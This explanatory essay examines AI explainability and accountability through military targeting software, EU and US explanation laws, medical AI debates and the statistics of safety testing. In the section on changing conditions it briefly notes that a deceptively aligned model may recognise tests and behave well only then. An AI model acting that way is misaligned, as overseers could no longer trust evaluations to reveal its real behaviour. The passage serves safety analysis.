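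Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it has found some anomalies. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes a new focus on civilian protection at the company. Nobody has published how many bad targets the function catches or misses. The function could worsen the problem Bloomberg's sources describe if officers take the absence of a flag to mean someone has checked the target.

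### A flight recorder for AI

In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing its investigation. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* in The Straits Times reported that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months and that officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest.

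The US military can disclose that AI was used in particular strikes when it chooses to. In February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped identify the targets. The monitoring group Airwars calls this the US military's first public statement linking AI to individual strikes.

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store timestamped records of what the sensors detected, what the system decided and the relevant parts of its internal state. They based the idea on aviation, where investigators use recordings to find the cause of a crash, and airlines and manufacturers then change their practice. They stress that a recorder is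 useful only as part of such an investigation process.

A recorder only has to save enough information for somebody else to work out an explanation later. With a neural network, the most valuable things to save are the exact input, the exact version of the model and any random values it used. Investigators could then rerun the model on altered inputs, or recover the activations and apply probes or feature graphs, which are too slow to use during the decision. They can do none of this if the developer has since updated the model and kept no copy of the old version.

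For a targeting system like Maven, useful records would include:

- which database entries and images it used for each target, and how old they were
- whether a person or the software first proposed the target, and how the software ranked it
- what appeared on each reviewer's screen, what the reviewer opened and for how long
- any warnings, and what people did about them
- who gave the final approval

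With these, investigators could tell whether the Minab site came from an old list or from a software recommendation, and whether anyone looked at a recent image. They could also assess AI's role in each decision separately, since software might have played no part in adding the school to the list but a large part in moving it to the first day.

The log would miss some causes. If an officer approved the site in ten seconds because she believed that Maven checked for stale data, the recorder would show how long she took but not what she believed. Investigators would have to ask her, and look at what she had been led to expect by her training and the contract with Palantir. Two people familiar with those contracts told Bloomberg that users' ideas about such tools often differ from the contractual terms.

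A recorder also helps the public only if someone independent can read it. In Tempe, a federal agency that neither built nor operated the car examined the logs and published the sequence of events to a tenth of a second. Central Command carried out the Minab strike, its head ordered the inquiry into it, and the Pentagon decides what to release.

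## What explanations does the law require?

In the European Union, a customer refused a phone contract can have a clearer right to an explanation than a patient whose scan a program has misread. The people on a military target list have no such right. The main rules in Europe and the United States differ in who owes the explanation and who receives it:

| Rule | Who has the duty | Who gets the information | Applies from |
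|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Articles 15 and 22 | Organisation that controls the data | Person affected by an automated decision | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Supplier of a high-risk system | Hospital or other organisation using it | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the system | Person affected by its decision | Originally 2 August 2026 |
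| US test for clinical software | Developer who wants an exemption | Health professional | December 2016 |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | US military | Commanders and operators | January 2023 (latest known version) |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the dates for Articles 13 and 14, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review.

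### A refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. A person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

An Austrian phone company refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract after the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet automatically rated her a bad risk. When she asked why, the firm said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score showing very good credit, which did not explain the refusal. The Austrian court handling her case saw clear signs that this information was false.

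The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and in plain language, so that she could understand which of her data the firm had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The firm had to explain the calculation however complex it was.

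The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible, but CK may have no way to tell whether hers is merely plausible. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted her to get the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores the firm had produced with the same rule over the surrounding year. With these she could have checked the firm's account. The Austrian court asked whether information is meaningful only if the person can verify it, and the Court of Justice did not make that a condition.

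A regulator or judge is better able to check. If a company says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling rejected an Austrian law that normally denied access in such cases. Data protection authorities can also demand any information they need for their work. An authority with these powers could have settled the dispute over whether COMPAS used race.

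### What a what-if explanation can show

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and a company can produce a correct one by rerunning its model with changed data, even if nobody understands how the model works internally.

Suppose the firm tells her, "We would have accepted you if you had lived at your address for two more years." If the firm has recorded the wrong moving date, she can have it corrected and contest the refusal. But the explanation could be true and still leave out that her age or sex also counted against her, which she would most want to challenge.

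A list of SHAP scores would be a riskier answer, because they do not reliably show what the Court wanted CK to know.

The GDPR right covers few medical decisions, because it applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, and a doctor usually makes the final choice. It may still apply where the doctor's choice is a formality. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it. A patient could try the same argument against a hospital whose staff almost always follow a program's rating, though it is unclear how much reliance would be enough.

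### The patients covered by Article 86

Article 86 of the AI Act also applies when a person makes the decision with a machine's help. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, the organisation using the system must explain what part the AI played and the "main elements of the decision". This duty applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

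The right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The medical uses on that list are emergency patient triage, the dispatch of ambulances, public bodies' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare, and risk assessment and pricing for health and life insurance. Software that diagnoses disease from scans is not on the list. It can still count as high-risk because it is a medical device, but Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason.

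Under Article 86, an emergency patient whom a program ranked as low priority could therefore ask the hospital for an explanation. The article does not give that right to a woman whose mammogram a program misread, and it also excludes systems that manage road traffic and other critical infrastructure. Separate safety laws govern cars.

Even when the law covers a patient, a truthful explanation could leave out the model's reasoning. A hospital might write, "A program rated your case as low priority, and the nurse agreed because your breathing was normal." That describes the program's role and the main elements of the decision, but it omits that the program had lowered its estimate of the patient's risk because of her asthma.

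A hospital might include a reason generated by the model in its explanation. Article 86 requires the explanation to be "clear and meaningful" but doesn't mention accuracy. Judges might apply the standard from CK's case and insist on an explanation of the procedure actually used. However, that standard comes from a ruling on a different law, and Article 86 concerns the decision as a whole more than the calculation.

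The date this right takes effect is also uncertain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it may already apply. However, the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, which could make the right hard to enforce before December 2027.

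Critics consider the right too narrow. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that the right matters only where the GDPR does not already give people an explanation, and only for uses on the list. The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for Article 86. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must give people enough insight to challenge a decision effectively. A vague account of the AI's role would fail that test even if it were true.

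### Information for the people using the system

Articles 13 and 14 are meant to help the doctor or other user, not the patient. Article 13 requires suppliers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must also provide instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a supplier whose system produces no explanations could argue that it has nothing to describe.

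Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. This is sensible, but awareness alone may not achieve much, because clinicians in experiments often followed wrong advice.

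Neither article sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful to the model. The phrase "correctly interpret" could be read as ruling out misleading explanations, but a supplier could present a heat map as an aid to interpretation without testing whether it depends on what the network learned. Inspectors would have to ask for the results of such a test, because a map that failed could look just as helpful on a hospital screen as one that passed.

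### When nobody can explain the model

Companies have two objections to these duties. One is commercial. For example, Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets relieved it of any duty to tell CK more. Disclosing the information to a judge or regulator largely answers this objection, although a company may still fear leaks.

The technical objection is harder to answer. No one can give a short, accurate account of everything a large neural network did to reach an output. Even with expert staff and full access to the model, Lindsey and colleagues often failed to trace how it reached an answer. A hospital that rents a language model for triage has neither the staff nor the access. If explaining what was "actually applied" meant giving a full account of the computation, the hospital could not comply.

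The Court's what-if suggestion makes the duty easier to meet. The hospital could also choose a model that people can read. A court using the CORELS rule list could explain a prediction in one sentence, as could a bank or triage desk with a similar model. The duty is therefore easiest to meet for credit scores and simple triage, and harder for scans and free text.

### The US exemption for software that doctors can check

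American law offers developers a reward for explaining. Software that helps a health professional decide can escape regulation as a medical device if the professional can check the reasons for its advice. Congress wrote this test into the 21st Century Cures Act in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January, sets out the four conditions. The software must:

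- not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace
- work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline
- support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement
- be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software

A network that reads X-rays therefore remains a device however good its explanations are, and so does software that advises patients directly. The FDA also excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the exemption, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. For example, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules for a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test,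 but the rules apply if the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition on independent review by describing in plain language what the software needs as input, how it works in general, what data they used and how it performed in validation studies. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected values. The guidance isn't binding, so developers may use another approach.

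Most of this information concerns how the software was built and tested. A doctor could learn from it that the developers had tested the software on few patients like hers. But the FDA does not ask for evidence that the reasons shown for a particular patient determined the recommendation.

Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic mainly because of a patient's recent hospital stays, but explains the recommendation with a paragraph about his symptoms. The doctor confirms the symptoms in his chart and prescribes the drug. Arguably, the program fails the statutory test, because she never saw the real basis for its advice. But if the developer treats the program as exempt, the FDA may never review it and discover the mismatch. The exemption therefore gives developers a reason to add a convincing explanation, but little reason to test whether it is faithful.

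Officials have been more concerned about regulating too much. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented a version of the clinical decision support guidance issued on 6 January as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that this version kept many existing policies and was not a fundamental shift toward deregulation.

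According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The software therefore doesn't have to list bad options, but someone has to decide that the other options are inappropriate, and a doctor who sees only one may not question that decision.

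### Directive 3000.09

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The latest known version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive is an internal policy and gives people outside the military no right to an explanation.

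The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The controls and displays must be easy for trained operators to understand. The technology and its data sources must also be transparent to relevant staff, and those staff must be able to audit and explain them, all to a degree that suits the consequences of a mistake.

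A display could meet the requirement to be understandable while giving a plausible but unfaithful explanation of why the system chose a target. The requirement about data sources is more demanding and could expose outdated intelligence like that reported in the Minab case.

It isn't clear that the directive covers software like Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a new definition that would treat the whole software-driven process leading to a strike as a weapon system.

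On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version, so the 2023 text probably still stands.

A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about a rushed update and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version cut testing or limited human judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends keeping the directive's basic structure and tightening its definitions. Military doctrine is already moving towards less human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting principles approved in April envisage systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The Pentagon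 says a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

Other Pentagon guidance on AI is weaker than the directive. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The results were published in October. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements did not align with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

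Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. The officials said more access to people who knew the guidelines would help. The office that helps teach the guidelines was authorised in 2023 to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three of those posts, and the watchdog thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

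## Is an explanation needed, and is it enough, when lives are at stake?

European and American rules ask for explanations but rarely for evidence that they are faithful. Such rules protect people only if an explanation is a safeguard in itself. The argument that it is runs roughly like this:

1. People should rely on a machine's decision about someone's life only if they can check its reasons.
2. An explanation gives the machine's actual reasons.
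3. Someone able to judge those reasons can do so in time.

Even if all of this is true, it shows only that people can check the decision. The decision can still be wrong, because sound reasoning can start from false data, such as an outdated entry in a target database. Critics also dispute each step.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London denies that doctors need reasons they can check. As *“Just” accuracy?* recounts, he points out that doctors often can't say how a treatment works, and that patients are no worse off for it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. Lithium has stabilised patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors are justified in using such drugs because trials show that they work.

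London also thinks a convincing theory can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They had higher rates of lung cancer and death than the comparison group, so the researchers stopped the trial early.

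London thinks the mistake in the pneumonia case would have been to use the model for a decision nobody had tested it on. He would limit each system to tasks researchers have tested it on, preferably against standard care, and have hospitals keep checking its accuracy. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls this kind of position the "Validation View".

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reject the comparison with drugs. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the operator has to understand how the machines can fail. They add that a hospital can both test a model thoroughly and ask for explanations. Lithium is also the same substance in every hospital, whereas a network's output can depend on the make of the scanner, and its developer may update it at any time.

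### Other ways to reach the same goals

The philosopher Maya Krishnan thinks interpretability is one means to other ends, and that people who treat it as the goal overlook other means. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) lists three problems she identifies for clinicians who can't follow a model's reasoning: they may not be justified in accepting its output, they can't detect bias or spurious reasoning, and they can't rationally settle a disagreement with it.

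A good test record can justify accepting an output without an explanation. Comparing error rates between groups of patients can reveal bias, but only in the groups someone thinks to compare.

Disagreements are harder to settle by track record. Suppose a doctor gets 80% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, a program gets 90% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the program is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and only the doctor is right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The program is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69%. A doctor who knows only these records should always defer to the program, but she will then be wrong in nearly a third of the disagreements. A faithful explanation could show her which ones, for example by revealing that the program had mistaken a fold in a gown for fluid.

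Grote takes a similarly practical view in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He considers opacity a problem insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings, or harder for clinicians to make good decisions with the model.

### 300,000 cases without a failure

If testing is to replace explanation, it has to be able to show that dangerous failures are rare. Suppose a program fails with probability p in each case, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is just 5%:

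(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000. Lowering that bound to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a failure. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that.

Few medical trials are close to this size. The Swedish mammography trial had about 53,000 women in its AI group. Even if a particular kind of failure had never occurred among them, the upper bound on its rate would have been about one in 18,000.

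### Driving to a safety record

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

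Showing that the cars are better takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock use the formula

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

where H is the human death rate per mile and λ is the fleet's true rate. The number 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than people do, the test takes about 11 billion miles. If they cause 5% fewer, it takes 215 billion, because the gap between the two rates is squared.

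Fleets have grown since then. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. At that pace, they would have reached the required 275 million by about July. But a single death would raise the distance required for the same bound to about 435 million miles.

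*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the estimates in billions of miles rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. It proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters most if the cars are much safer than human drivers. If they cause 80% fewer deaths, an exact calculation gives an 87% chance that about 580 million miles of driving would be enough to show they are safer. They could pass that test with up to two deaths.

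Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them comes sooner. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues compared 7.1 million driverless Waymo miles with human benchmarks and found an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury. That is good evidence of fewer injuries on the roads where these cars drive. Concluding that the cars also cause fewer deaths requires assuming that whatever prevents the injuries also prevents deaths.

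The death rate with human drivers also changes. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a rate of around 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. A self-driving fleet that is safer than today's drivers may not be safer than drivers ten years from now, who will have safer cars.

### When conditions change

The 3/n bound holds only if future cases resemble the tested ones and the system stays the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, agrees with the engineer Phil Koopman that these assumptions are normally wrong. It still calls the calculation useful because it shows how overoptimistic a claim is even in the best possible conditions.

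Suppose a program has advised on 300,000 patients without a failure, and 1% of them were taking a certain blood thinner. The bound for all patients is one in 100,000. But any failures might occur only in patients on that drug, so the same result allows a failure rate of one in 1,000 among them. If the program moves to a clinic where 20% of patients take the drug, its failure rate there could be

0.2 × 1/1,000 = 1/5,000

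which is 20 times the original bound. If none of the tested patients had taken the drug, the test would give no bound for them at all.

Updating the program has a similar effect. Strictly speaking, a new version has no tested cases unless engineers have separate evidence that it behaves like the old one.

*Stop comparing spells* warns that a black box trained on one population may fail badly in another, and that nobody may notice until it has harmed someone. An advanced model can also behave differently when it is being tested. Barez and colleagues say that behavioural safety measures are not robust against deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. If such a model behaves well because it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem.

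### Finding a fault before it kills

A person reading a model can sometimes find in minutes a fault that a trial would miss. Suppose a dangerous rule causes the death of one patient in 10,000. The chance that a trial with 5,000 patients in the AI group records no such death is

(1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

so six in ten trials of that size would miss the fault completely. If one patient did die, staff might not connect the death with the program. Tests on stored records can be worse still, since no number of old records would have exposed the asthma rule as dangerous.

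Cinà and colleagues therefore want developers to use explanations to discard models that make no clinical sense before a trial starts. Explanations could also suggest which patient characteristics researchers should balance between the trial's groups. Trials are slow and expensive, and they often recruit people who differ from ordinary patients, so this could save time and spare patients unnecessary trials.

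But as London's examples show, doctors can find a false theory convincing or dismiss a real pattern. Developers who discard every odd-looking model will lose some good ones. Explanations are better here for choosing what to test than for deciding whether the model is safe.

### The false hope of explaining one decision

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, doubt that explanations help with individual patients and advocate rigorous validation instead. As Cinà and colleagues summarise their argument, explanations can be useful for studying a model in general, but someone looking at a single case often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense and has to fall back on intuition. Günther and colleagues report that Ghassemi and colleagues call this the "interpretability gap". For example, a method highlights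 part of a scan, but a person has to decide what the highlighting means.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, says that explanations should be used to audit and monitor systems and catch their flaws. An auditor can compare thousands of explanations, take as long as she needs and test her suspicions, while a doctor treating one patient can rarely do any of these things.

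Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mostly concerns images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor can't know whether the network recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. But in a patient record, an entry such as blood glucose has a clear meaning, and the doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason. If a reason looks odd, she can also report it, and it may turn out to affect many patients.

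This reply is convincing for readable models but less so for SHAP scores, which a doctor can misread even if she knows what glucose is.

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations even when they don't match the model's computation. They cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. With saliency maps, the radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than with the black box alone, and they were more likely to overrule the program when it was wrong. Other studies have had mixed results, so a hospital can't assume the same gain from its own maps. Hatherley and colleagues also concede a good deal to London, since they justify an explanation by its results in a trial, as he would justify a black box.

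Hatherley and colleagues also point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, yet people rely on them. The comparison is fair, but a fault in a widely used program can affect patients in every hospital that runs it, not just one doctor's patients, as a doctor's bad habit would. People's trust is also not good evidence that an explanation helps them. In one study the paper mentions, people reported about as much trust when given explanations with no real content as when given genuine ones.

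### What doctors owe their patients

Some philosophers think patients should get reasons even if a black box is reliable. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors who can't explain their decisions provide less effective and less respectful care. He would allow black boxes only when the patient's situation is desperate or the doctor can confirm the result independently, as a writer can with a spellchecker's suggestions.

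The demand for reasons is especially strong when patients compete for treatment. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fair procedures for allocating medical resources require explainability. If a program that is right 95% of the time decides which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed, the one who is refused can't tell from that figure whether the program counted her disability, or a typing error, against her.

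*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* considers decisions to stop treatment that doctors believe can't help. A lack of openness contributes to many disputes with families, who may not know whether the doctors consider the treatment useless or the hospital is rationing it. A black-box model is poorly suited to these conversations, though the paper allows that a more accurate prognosis might make up for its opacity.

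The doctor has to explain the decision, which may not require explaining how the network computed its output. Hatherley and colleagues describe a proposal for "institutional explanations", which cover, for example, why the developer deserves trust and what it did to avoid bias. A doctor could also say, "We tested this program on 5,000 patients like you, and it was right for nine in ten." If true, that is a real reason to rely on the program, but it won't help the patient find a mistake in her own record.

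A review of this debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. That seems right when a doctor can check the program's advice another way, such as by looking at the scan herself, but it is less reassuring if she almost always accepts the advice.

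### What other kinds of evidence show

A randomised trial compares what happens to patients with and without the program. Unlike tests on stored data, it includes the program's effect on doctors. But its main result is an average, and an explanation can suggest which patients' results might differ from it.

Uncertainty estimates warn the doctor about individual cases. One method, conformal prediction, can work like this:

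1. Take 99 past patients with known diagnoses, and record how improbable the program rated each correct diagnosis.
2. Sort these values from least to most improbable and find the 95th.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis that the program rates no more improbable than that value.

If the new patient comes from the same population, the list will contain the right diagnosis at least 95% of the time. A long list indicates high uncertainty. The guarantee is an average, so it could hold even if the lists were right for only 60% of patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, as long as they were right for 99% of everyone else. It also no longer applies when the population changes. An X-ray network may assign high confidence to a diagnosis for a bad reason, such as which hospital took the image, and an explanation might reveal this.

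Formal verification can prove that a network never gives a forbidden output for any input in a stated range. Like explanations that come with a proof, it is hard to scale up, and someone has to state the requirement mathematically. This is easy for "asthma never lowers the predicted risk" but hard for "the car brakes for every pedestrian", because nobody has a formula for which images contain a pedestrian. Explanations can help engineers decide which properties are worth proving.

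Monitoring after release covers the conditions in which people really use the system, but it detects harm only after it has happened. Incident counts also need to be adjusted for how much people use the system. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided self-driving incidents by autonomous miles driven in California. The monthly number of incidents barely rose and the rate per mile tended to fall, but neither trend was statistically significant. The average was 1.67 incidents per million miles. This isn't really comparable with the human drivers' rate of roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, because the incidents include near misses and some happened outside California. When monitoring detects a problem, explanations can help engineers find its cause.

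### Safety cases

A safety case brings different kinds of evidence together. It is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. For a triage program, the main claim might be that patients at this hospital are no more likely to die than they were when nurses ranked them alone. That could rest on three narrower claims:

- The program did at least as well as nurses in a trial.
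- This hospital's patients and equipment are similar to those in the trial.
- Staff will notice and switch to the old procedure if the program starts to fail.

If the hospital buys new equipment, the safety case shows which claim someone has to check again.

Evidence from before release also makes each later test more informative. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes work on how much failure-free driving should add to engineers' existing confidence in a car's safety. Suppose they think a car's death rate is either one-tenth or double that of human drivers. The chance of driving 100 million miles without a death is about 90% for the safer car and 11% for the more dangerous one. If design reviews and simulations had already made the engineers 90% confident that the car was the safer one, this record should raise their confidence to about 99%. If they had started at 50%, it would reach only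 89%. The result therefore depends on the quality of the earlier evidence, and engineers can easily overrate their own design.

Kalra and Paddock recommend simulations, scenario tests and pilot studies in addition to test driving, but they expect some uncertainty to remain when cars go on sale. They want regulators to plan from the start to revise the rules as evidence comes in.

An explanation can support a specific claim in a safety case, for example that an X-ray network doesn't use the metal token in the corner of the image. The case then also needs evidence that the explanation is faithful. An engineer could provide some by removing the token from many images and checking that the diagnoses stay the same. This wouldn't support the broader claim that the network's diagnosis doesn't depend on which hospital took the X-ray.
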